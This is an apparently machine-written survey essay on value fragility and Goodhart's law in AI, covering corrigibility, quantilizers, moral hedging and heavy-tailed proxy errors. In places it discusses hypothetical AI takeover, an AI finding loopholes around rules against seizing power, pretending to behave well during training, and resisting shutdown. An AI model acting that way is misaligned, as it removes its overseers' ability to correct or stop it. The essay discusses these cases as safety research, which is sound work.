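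An optimist might respond that an agent that makes one bad decision in a million is still far better than one whose every decision serves a worthless goal. This seems right if the bad decisions are scattered and do limited damage. Over a million decisions, such an agent has about a 63% chance of making at least one bad one, but the rest of its work could still produce a good future. The argument is weaker for a maximizer, because if it badly overrates even one outcome, it may choose that outcome. Even so, some critics of the analogy think partial failures, such as a civilization that gives too much weight to the wrong things, are more likely than a universe with no value at all.

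### Which errors, and in which agents

Much of the disagreement persists because people ask whether value is fragile without saying which changes they mean. Fragility is how much the worth of the future varies when something about the agents shaping it varies slightly. That variation could come from removing a few training examples or from altering a finished agent's utility function, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

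The effect of a small error also depends on what the agent does with its values. Grace points out that only goals about the distant future give an agent much reason to transform the universe. A person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to become a better player. The same mistake about chess would do little harm in that person but might do a lot in an agent that wanted to win every game for the next million years. People's expectations about AI matter for the same reason. Someone who expects one system to take over suddenly may call value fragile, while someone who expects many systems that people can keep correcting may call it robust, even if they agree about how good every possible future would be.

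It is also unclear what makes a change slight. Two outcomes that a person would consider very different, such as a crowd of happy people and a crowd of actors pretending to be happy, may be close together in a network's internal representation. Optimists answer that networks have become good at learning which things are alike in vision and speech, where simple rules failed. Pessimists reply that nobody can yet verify whether a network has learned the human notion of similarity or a different one that agrees with it on the available tests. The same evidence can fail to persuade either side, because optimists are predicting what will probably happen and pessimists want a guarantee before anyone relies on the network.

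On the rounded hill, the loss from an error depends on its direction as well as its size. Near the top, stopping a distance *x* away loses roughly ½*cx*², where *c* measures how sharply the ground curves in that direction. Suppose *c* is 1 towards the east and 1,000 towards the north. An agent that ends up 0.1 units too far east loses 0.005, but one that ends up 0.1 units too far north loses 5. If something prevents the agent from moving north at all, even a proxy that is badly wrong about that direction does no harm.

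Grace's criticism of the classic examples is still sound given these distinctions. Deleting a value changes a value function a lot, even if it takes only a short edit to the description, so the examples don't show that small errors are generally disastrous. Armstrong's result about W also holds, but only if the error is small at every outcome the agent could choose. Realistic faces are evidence that training can make errors small on typical cases, which is a weaker condition. The argument from independent values holds where goods add up and no single good can absorb most of the resources or do unlimited harm.

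## The view that agents should be built to tolerate errors in their values

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that nobody has to build an AI that optimizes its values to the extreme. He grants, for the sake of argument, that optimizing very hard for long-term values that aren't exactly right would produce a world people consider roughly worthless. He also grants that current training methods probably can't get an AI's values exactly right. But he thinks developers should aim for the easier goal of building an AI that follows instructions and turns down any opportunity to resist shutdown or seize power.

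Yudkowsky calls the two targets "sovereign" and "corrigible" AI. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want after reflection, so people could let it shape all future galaxies with no way of stopping it. A corrigible AI has different values from people but somehow still doesn't take over. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, since it could do more good in control. So getting an AI's long-term values right and getting it to leave people in charge are separate problems. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better target for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail.

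### Rules about actions

Carlsmith relies on motives that, like side constraints, apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves a lie, even if this leads it to tell five lies later. He wants an AI to treat instructions the same way and follow the ones it has now, including an instruction to shut down, even though shutting down will prevent it from following later ones.

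Such an AI could still work towards distant goals. If someone tells it to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law, it plans how to make the money and obeys the law because following the instruction involves both. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it.

Carlsmith suspects that motives of this kind tolerate more error, and he explains why with an analogy. Suppose a network has learned a slightly wrong concept of a cat. It will probably still do well at picking out the cats in a collection of photographs, even unfamiliar ones. But if its task is to make the most catlike picture possible, the same error might ruin the result, as with the highest-scoring face. He thinks a rule against seizing power is more like sorting photographs. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses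 among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action.

Carlsmith also imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. Two honest people might disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and that alone is no reason to expect one of them to cheat when something unusual happens. Even if the AI looked for the most schmonest action, that action wouldn't obviously involve taking over the world. A slightly wrong long-term goal is more dangerous because power helps achieve almost any such goal.

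The rule also doesn't have to be the AI's only motive. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI with some long-term ambition attempts a takeover only if the gain outweighs its aversion to the methods and to the risk of failure. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so powerful that it could take over with almost no downside, so any open-ended desire is enough to motivate a takeover. People can restrict the options of a less powerful AI, so its motives don't need to be as reliable. Carlsmith places most of his hope in these intermediate AIs, which could help people work out how to make stronger ones safe.

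His evidence is that current AI systems mostly follow instructions in situations their training didn't cover. This is encouraging, but few of those situations gave an AI a real opportunity to seize power. He also says he hasn't seen anyone argue that rules about actions are fragile in the way long-term values might be. That is a fair challenge to the other side, although his own case that such rules are robust is mostly an intuition and an analogy.

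### Ways around a rule

Carlsmith accepts several objections. The best known is that an agent with a long-term goal will find the nearest route to it that its rules don't forbid. An AI that never lies might still take over by making true statements from which people draw false conclusions. Its goal leads it to cases at the exact boundary of the rule, which are harder to classify correctly than ordinary photographs.

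Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but gets past the AI's rule. An AI that considers ten plans will almost never encounter one, but an AI that searches a billion plans for the most profitable will find about a thousand. If harmful plans tend to be more profitable, it will probably choose one. Carlsmith notes that even an AI with ideal human virtues might find a virtuous route to power if enough routes were available. This is one reason he wants to restrict the AI's options as well as its motives.

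A rule can also have the wrong weight. If the weight is too low, the AI will break the rule when enough is at stake. But an absolute rule against lying might make the AI obsessed with reducing the probability that anything it says counts as a lie, and several absolute rules give no answer when every option breaks one. Carlsmith's best guess is that rules should have finite weights. Developers would then have to get the weights roughly right, which is easier than getting them exactly right.

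Carlsmith's other main concern is whether good behavior in training will continue once an AI has a real opportunity to seize power. The AI may have been pretending. Even if it wasn't, the rules it follows may prove shallow when it has more options, or may stop applying when it starts to think about the world in different terms. An AI that won't lie might also build another AI that will. Carlsmith doesn't think his argument makes these problems easier, and he expects an AI with strange motives to be harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs that are smarter than people, and hopes that earlier systems will help find an alternative.

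A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that training would make such rules a deep part of an AI's motivation. Training rewards the AI for completing its task, so the AI may come to see a person who wants to stop it as an obstacle. The commenter would rather give the AI the goal of empowering the people it works for, so that its planning and its rules don't conflict. But this replaces a rule about actions with a goal about outcomes. If the AI had a slightly wrong idea of what it means to empower someone, it would optimize for that idea as it would for any other goal.

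### Giving weight to other people's values

Carlsmith mentions another exception to fragility, for value systems that place some weight on how well things go by other people's values. He calls such value systems "nice". If an agent is nice enough, its efforts make things go better by other people's values even if its own values are very different from theirs.

How much people benefit from a small weight on their values depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and gives 90% of the weight to its own project and 10% to people's values, and the value it gets from each is the square root of the resources it spends on it. It does best by spending about 1.2 units on people. Its own project then gets only 0.6% less value than it would from all 100 units, while people get 11% of the value they would get from all 100. But if both kinds of value grow in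 direct proportion to resources, the agent spends nothing on people, because every unit does more for its own project. A small weight on people's values therefore helps most when the agent's own wants have diminishing returns, or when people's wants take few resources to satisfy.

Carlsmith sympathizes with the worry that niceness is itself a narrow target. An agent that optimizes hard for a wrong idea of what people want might do as much damage as one that ignores them. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, imagine an AI that grants somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Human niceness may also have emerged from accidents of history that AI training wouldn't repeat.

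### Choosing at random from the better options

A different approach is to leave a flawed proxy in place and limit how hard the agent optimizes it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts with a probability distribution over actions that people trust, such as how likely a human is to take each action. It ranks the actions by proxy value, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of these at random according to their probabilities. At *q* = 1 it imitates the human, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

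MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI whose task is to cure cancer. A plan that reduces cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease might get a very high proxy value. But a human would almost never choose it, so a quantilizer probably wouldn't either.

The limit on harm follows from how the quantilizer chooses. Keeping only the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So if an action *a* has probability *D*(*a*) in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm the action causes, which is zero or more. Then:

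expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)/*q* = baseline harm/*q*

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions. One causes a disaster with a harm of 1, and the rest are harmless, so the baseline harm is 0.0001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest proxy value. If the disastrous action has the highest proxy value of all, a maximizer takes it every time, but the quantilizer takes it only one time in a hundred. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 0.01.

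The bound is the same whatever is wrong with the proxy, which makes it attractive when nobody knows where the errors are, but it varies with the choice of *q*. The table applies quantilizers to the earlier three-outcome example, where A is good, B is mediocre, and C is rare and worthless but has the highest proxy value.

| *q* | Chance of C | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
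| 1 | 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Much like raising the optimization pressure, reducing *q* makes the true value rise at first and then drop to zero. The proxy value never falls, so someone who tracked only it would have no reason to stop reducing *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

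### What the guarantee needs

The most important requirement is a trustworthy distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. Training a model to imitate people is a natural approach, but the model might imitate them badly. People's actions are also fairly safe partly because people have limited power, so their behavior in ordinary jobs may not be a good guide to what is safe for an agent that can redesign an economy.

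Harm also has to be rare in the trusted distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs and a limit on how far the agent can move from its starting distribution. When the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, the limited agent ends with a true reward of about 0.60, compared with 0.40 for a more flexible one under strong optimization. But the limit gives little protection if the overrated output is already common, and the true reward can fall to about 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87. The quantilizer bound would still hold, but it wouldn't help much because the baseline harm is already high.

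The derivation also assumed that harm is never negative, so unexpected benefits can't cancel it out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 100 units of good, the other half do 100 units of harm, and the proxy counts neither. The average harm is zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Carey shows that when the proxy can underrate and overrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. When there is a limit on how much it can underrate them, by Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee to someone who knows only that the trusted distribution does well enough on average. In Carey's small experiments with three simulated games, quantilizers did better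 than maximizers in every game but clearly beat imitation in only one.

The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that makes many decisions. With *q* = 0.1, each decision can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so five decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100,000 times as likely. This matters if harmless steps can combine into a harmful sequence. Treating a whole plan as one action keeps these factors from multiplying, but then people have to trust the distribution of whole plans.

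A quantilizer might also hand its work to an agent without the same limits. MIRI hopes it would rarely do so, because building a maximizer would be a bizarre action for a human. That seems reasonable if few people build powerful AIs, but less so if delegating to one has become normal. Still, limiting an agent's actions is probably safer than limiting its goal, because an agent whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips might still get rid of anyone who could switch it off.

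### Whether less optimization means less value

The obvious objection is that an agent that optimizes less achieves less. If its value function is correct, a quantilizer gives up value with no benefit. If a task is so hard that a human would find a good solution only once in a trillion attempts, an agent that reliably finds one needs a *q* of around one in a trillion. The bound then guarantees almost nothing unless disasters are much rarer than one in a trillion among the trusted actions.

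Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If people constrain the agent enough, there is some proxy that improves on the present, however little information they can give the agent about the true values. Cross and colleagues also favor designs that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers, over relying only on training before deployment. But Goldilocks' Law guarantees only some improvement, and only for a suitable proxy, so the regret could still be large.

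Carlsmith's partial answer is that the restraint doesn't have to be permanent. People could use safe AIs to help them decide what to do with more powerful ones, including whether to create a sovereign at all. But this assumes that nobody less careful builds an unrestrained agent in the meantime. Some people argue that only a benevolent sovereign or enforced limits on AI development could prevent this. Carlsmith thinks they haven't adequately defended the assumption that attackers would have enough of an advantage to make other defenses fail. He also thinks people could ask corrigible superintelligences for help with the problem.

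### Hedging across moral theories

An agent could also avoid relying on a single value function. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) proposes that an AI keep several theories of what would count as harm, weighted by probability, and reject any action that is too likely to cause it. To avoid underestimating the risk, the AI can use the most pessimistic theory. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, 1% and 20% under three theories, it assumes 20%, which is guaranteed not to be too low as long as the true theory is one of the three. But each additional theory can only make the AI more cautious, and with enough theories one of them will probably forbid every useful action.

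Another way to hedge is to preserve options, but this has limits if the agent never learns which values are right. Suppose it must choose between two futures and has no idea which of two value functions is correct. One function assigns 1 to the first future and 0 to the second, and the other does the reverse. If the agent chooses the first future with probability *p*, its expected value is *p* on one function and 1 − *p* on the other, and the smaller of these is at most ½. So a maximally uncertain agent can't guarantee more than half of the attainable value. With ten futures and ten value functions, each assigning 1 to a different future and 0 to the rest, it can't guarantee more than a tenth.

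This limit applies to a completely ignorant agent, and an agent with a nearly right theory already knows a lot. Preserving options also works much better if the agent can learn. If waiting loses 5% of the value and then reveals which function is correct, the agent can get the other 95%. If it waits and learns nothing, it has lost the 5% and still has to guess.

If the agent has to act before it knows which moral theory is correct, it might average the theories, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. It then needs to put them on a common scale. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, calls this an exchange rate problem and gives the example of total and average wellbeing. Suppose someone chooses weights that make the two equally important for today's population. If the population grows a thousandfold and average wellbeing stays the same, the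 total counts for a thousand times as much as the average, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) shows how much can depend on the scale. It compares three utilitarian theories and treats each as equally likely. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. The common-sense utopia in the table is a future with a hundred billion happy, free people and very little suffering.

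| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

On this scale, the common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.533, so it is about as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. But the calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same under all three theories, an assumption MacAskill and Moorhouse consider arbitrary.

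They use the theories to compare two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. With the values in the table, the safe option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, almost entirely because the theory with only an upper limit assigns such a low value to the worst future.

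Another way to set the scale is to find what pairs of theories have in common. Suffering is arguably equally bad on the theory with no limits and the theory with only an upper limit, so the worst future should have the same value on both. This requires multiplying every value in the "no limits" column by 10,000. The safe option then scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, which reverses the verdict even though the theories and their probabilities are the same. A statistical method that gives each theory's values the same variance makes the two options nearly equal, with the safe one slightly ahead.

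MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the scale in the table because it depends on how much of the universe people can reach. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the table's scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of the theory with no limits to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the other two methods more plausible but don't settle on one. An agent that hedges might therefore include the correct theory, give it a reasonable probability, and still make a terrible choice because its scale is wrong.

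Philosophers have proved that some sets of attractive principles about populations are contradictory. In a typical proof, the principles require each population in a series to be at least as good as the one before, but also require the first to be better than the last. Eckersley suggests treating this as a sign of uncertainty and letting the agent leave some comparisons open instead of forcing them all onto one scale. At least two comparisons have to be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would together settle it. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores agents that have no utility function.

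An agent that leaves comparisons open still has to decide what to do when it faces one. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and doing research to break the tie, and considers none of them ideal. Even doing nothing can favor some values over others. If an agent left other star systems untouched, some environmentalists would approve, but anyone who thinks a planet full of flourishing lives is better than a barren one might think that most of the future's potential value had been lost.

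## Whether the error is small everywhere or only on average

A short proof shows why regret can be at most twice the proxy's uniform error. Let *U* be the true values and *P* the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most *e* on every outcome. Call the best available outcome *b* and the outcome the agent chooses *c*. The proxy overrates *c* by at most *e*, so *U*(*c*) is at least *P*(*c*) − *e*. The agent chose *c* over *b*, so *P*(*c*) is at least *P*(*b*). And the proxy underrates *b* by at most *e*, so *P*(*b*) is at least *U*(*b*) − *e*. Together:

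*U*(*c*) ≥ *P*(*c*) − *e* ≥ *P*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2*e*

For example, suppose *e* is 0.05 and the best outcome is worth 0.80, but the proxy gives it only 0.75. The agent might prefer an outcome worth 0.71 because the proxy gives it 0.76. It loses 0.09, and it could never lose more than 0.10.

The proof doesn't depend on how many outcomes there are or how hard the agent searches, so neither can raise the limit. It also covers gambles, because if the gap is at most *e* on each outcome, it is at most *e* on any average of outcomes.

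One commenter on Carlsmith's discussion of value fragility concludes that Goodhart problems concern generalization, not approximation. In a well-known story, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras was a reasonable measure of progress while people only hunted them, but it wasn't even approximately right once the breeding started. On this view, a slightly wrong value function is harmless if it remains only slightly wrong in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

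This supports graceful degradation, but only for proxies whose error is small everywhere, and people can usually measure only the average error. If the average is 0.001, the proxy's error on an outcome that makes up 1% of the test cases can be at most 0.1, since a larger error would push the average above 0.001. On an outcome that makes up one case in a thousand, the error can be 1, which is the whole scale. The average therefore puts no useful limit on the error for rarer outcomes, and a powerful agent may well choose one of those.

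The agent's own choices also change which outcomes are typical. In the earlier three-outcome example, the average error was correctly measured as 0.017 over the outcomes that were typical before the agent started optimizing. Over the outcomes the agent actually gets, the average error is about 0.41 at an optimization pressure of *k* = 50 and nearly 1 at *k* = 100.

### Ruinous proxies that pass the test

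Cross and colleagues study how strict a test has to be to exclude every catastrophic proxy. They call a proxy catastrophic if the expected true value falls to that of the worst possible state as optimization pressure grows without limit. This must happen for every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability, and for every optimization method that concentrates probability on the proxy's highest-scoring states. A weaker definition only requires the expected true value to end up at or below a chosen level.

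These are the values in their railway example:

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This proxy is catastrophic because only the crash gets the highest score. If both trains going straight also scored 1.0, some optimizers would choose that setting instead, so the proxy would no longer count as catastrophic, though it would still be terrible to rely on.

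Their first theorem concerns a world with finitely many states and a test that limits the share of states on which the proxy is wrong. If people regard no state as perfect (worth exactly 1), a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one wrong state. The proof generalizes the railway example by building a proxy that copies the true values but changes the worst state's value to 1. In the railway example with twenty switches, someone who checked 10,000 settings at random would have a 99% chance of missing the crash, but a strong enough maximizer would find it every time.

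Perfect states give some protection. If 30 out of 100 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 31. It must underrate all 30 perfect states, since any it rated correctly would tie for the highest score, and overrate a bad one. Cross and colleagues find this mildly encouraging, because people who value many states highly can tolerate more mistakes. However, the protection only works if the proxy's scores are also capped at 1. A proxy that could give the crash a score of 1.1 would need only one mistake to be catastrophic.

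This test counts mistakes but ignores their size. A proxy that was wrong by 0.001 on every state would fail as badly as possible, although maximizing it would lose at most 0.002. The second model fixes this by counting only errors above some tolerance. It also replaces the list of states with a continuous space, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. A catastrophic proxy can then pass, however small the tolerance and the permitted share of mistakes. The proof constructs one by adding a spike to the true values at the worst state. The spike is high enough that the proxy ranks that state highest, and thin enough that the test almost never samples it.

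A spike like this requires the proxy to change very quickly between neighboring states, which a smooth proxy can't do. Suppose the gap between proxy and true values changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance, every state is within 0.02 of one that people have checked, and no checked state has a gap above 0.01. The gap is then at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05 everywhere, so the agent loses at most 0.10. If states differ in only one respect, which ranges from 0 to 1, this takes 25 evenly spaced checks. If they differ in ten such respects, it takes 25^10 checks, or about 95 trillion. So checking a smooth proxy can guarantee that the error is small everywhere, but anything as complicated as the real world would need impossibly many checks. Networks may do much better than this worst case, but that would have to come from how they learn, since smoothness alone isn't enough.

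In a third model, Cross and colleagues consider the proxies that Neth set aside, which include everything people value but trade those things off at the wrong rates. They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave less money for meals. The agent will always choose a point on the frontier, where it can't improve one without reducing the other. But one end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some proxy that values both goods is highest there. In general, optimizing a proxy of this kind can leave the true value at or below a given level exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value that low.

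The value lost to a wrong exchange rate depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose true value is 2*a* + *b* and the agent maximizes the proxy *a* + 2*b*. If the squares of *a* and *b* can sum to at most 1, the agent gets 80% of the best available value. If instead *a* and *b* can sum to at most 1, it puts everything into *b* and gets 50%. The theorem allows exchange rates wrong by a factor of a million, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier result that weights within 10% of the correct ones preserve about 82% of the value.

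A ruinous proxy can pass the test in all three models, but this doesn't mean that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Trained networks seem to favor simple functions, which probably makes an isolated spike less likely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so turning this preference into a probability requires further assumptions.

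### When the error is random

Another approach is to treat each outcome's proxy score as its true value plus a random error, and to calculate what an agent gets on average. An agent that picks high scores selects partly for high true value and partly for errors that raise the score, so the outcome it chooses is usually worth less than its score.

The simplest case is when true values and errors both follow bell curves. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the share of a very high score that is real:

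(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the true values, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which measures how much the true value and the error rise and fall together. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.25, and the error is independent of the true value, then *c* is 0 and the share is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An outcome with a score of 5 is then worth about 4 on average, and one with a score of 10 is worth about 8.

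The chosen outcome is worth a fifth less than its score, but the regret is smaller than that because even the best available outcome would be worth less than the highest score. Among a million such outcomes, the best is worth 4.86 on average. The one with the highest score scores about 5.43 and is worth about 4.35, which is 89% of the best. Halving the typical size of the error reduces the loss from 11% to 3%. This is graceful degradation, even though the error follows a bell curve and so has no upper limit. So a good result doesn't always require the error to be small everywhere, although that is enough.

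Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The proxy becomes less informative as the agent becomes more selective. In this example, its correlation with true value falls from 0.89 over all outcomes to about 0.35 among the top one in a million. But the average true value of the selected outcomes keeps rising towards its maximum. In the weak form of the law, that average stays below some level short of the maximum, however hard the agent optimizes. In the strong form, it falls to its minimum.

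The earlier paper *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses some of the same words differently. It considers only the correlation among the highest-scoring outcomes. Goodhart's law holds in the weak form if that correlation is close to zero, which makes further optimization useless, and in the strong form if it is negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

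Which form occurs depends mostly on how common extreme errors are. Each entry in the table is the average true value of the outcomes whose scores exceed the threshold. True values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The error is independent of them and has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each column. The power-law error is heavy-tailed, with a (0.06/*x*)^2.5 chance of exceeding any *x* above 0.06.

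| Threshold | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The three errors have similar typical sizes and do about equally well under mild selection, but under strong selection their results differ greatly. To exceed a threshold of 2, an outcome worth 1 needs an error above 1, while a worthless outcome needs an error above 2. With the bell curve, errors above 2 are so much rarer than errors above 1 that almost no worthless outcomes exceed the threshold. With the exponential error, they are about 22,000 times rarer, and this ratio is the same at every threshold, so the average stops improving. With the power law, they are less than six times rarer. At a threshold of 10, the two outcomes need errors above 9 and 10, and errors above 10 are only 1.3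 times rarer than errors above 9. Very high scores then result almost entirely from luck, and the agent does about as well as it would by choosing at random.

A high correlation between proxy and true values therefore gives little reassurance if the error is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, in their power-law case, selecting fewer than about half of the options can be harmful when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.99, the threshold is about 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

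They also simulate a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The proxy for user satisfaction errs only in underestimating this effect, and its correlation with the true goal is 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest proxy score has a true score of 986, while the best has 56,539. The proxy's choice gets less than 2% of the attainable value because of a mistake about one number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how a system that changes its users could turn a modest misjudgment into a heavy-tailed error.

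### When the error depends on the outcome

The table assumes that bad outcomes are no more likely than good ones to get a lucky error. This is probably too optimistic for an agent that can deceive the people judging it, since it might have more to hide when its plan is harmful. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, if true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the share is −0.25. Each additional point of proxy score then reduces the expected true value by a quarter of a point. For bell curves, they rule this out by assuming that true value varies more than the error, which is one way to say precisely that the proxy is nearly right.

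When errors have heavy tails, a small average error doesn't rule out great harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value. The only difference between levels is that extreme errors are more common for worse outcomes. As the agent selects for higher scores, the expected true value falls without limit. No test of average accuracy would reveal the problem, even one that examined good and bad outcomes separately.

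Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that lighter tails aren't always safer when error and true value are related. In their example, the largest errors tend to occur on the least valuable outcomes. Outcomes scoring above 10 have an average true value of roughly 0.01 under one version of the error and roughly 0.001 under a version with a lighter tail. Safety therefore depends on where extreme errors occur as well as how common they are.

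Training a language model often includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. An agent can raise its average score by one point if it gets an extra 1,000 points in one case out of 1,000, or an extra million points in one case out of a million. The second method changes its behavior much less often, and the penalty becomes negligible if such errors are common enough to begin with. The score can then grow without limit while true value stays at its starting level. A quantilizer avoids this because it limits how much more likely any action can become.

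Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. They examined two models that score text and found scores consistent with light tails, but they doubt that the errors are independent. They also point out that the agents in their heavy-tailed result exist, but training might not find them.

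The method of selection also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers a system that generates *n* answers and picks the one with the highest score. For a class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected score can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of *n*, so a small change in the system's behavior can't produce a very large expected score. But the class excludes power laws, and a limit on the score doesn't ensure that the chosen answer is good.

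### How much a designer would have to specify

These random models rely on an assumed distribution of errors. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true values a proxy would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximize it. They consider agents with fixed goals about outcomes and define a catastrophe by comparison with two agents that know nothing about what people want. One is incompetent, like a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and do nothing more. The other is extremely competent but has an arbitrary goal, and would rearrange the world to achieve it. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two agents' performance.

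Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop the comparison further in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They use two reference values. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the second, called orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent moves things from the first towards the second. They illustrate orthogonal value with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A world of randomly chosen blocks contains nothing that players spent years building, but it is still better than a world designed to horrify them, such as a city of giant spider-shaped buildings for someone with a phobia of spiders.

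Like the earlier comparison with the status quo, this measure separates cases that regret treats as similar. Suppose the best available future is worth 100, the future without the agent is worth 8, and orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 10 has made things better, while one that achieves 1 has destroyed seven eighths of what people would otherwise have had, yet their regrets are 90 and 99. Cross and colleagues are stricter and reserve the word "catastrophic" for proxies that lead to the worst possible state, which is closer to what a malicious agent would choose.

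The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to pick one out. The second is one divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones in case most turn out to be impossible.

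Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, maximizing an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.001, and any particular outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The first factor is about 4 bits and the second is a million, so a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single safe outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes. Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem takes as given.

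### Limited capability and smooth values

A simple calculation helps explain Goldilocks' Law, the result from Marklund and colleagues that a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present. At very low pressure, the change in expected true value is proportional to the covariance between proxy and true values across the agent's starting behavior. So if the proxy is usually higher for better outcomes, the first steps increase expected true value, even if the proxy is badly wrong about something rare. Average accuracy matters at first, but errors on extreme outcomes matter more as the pressure rises.

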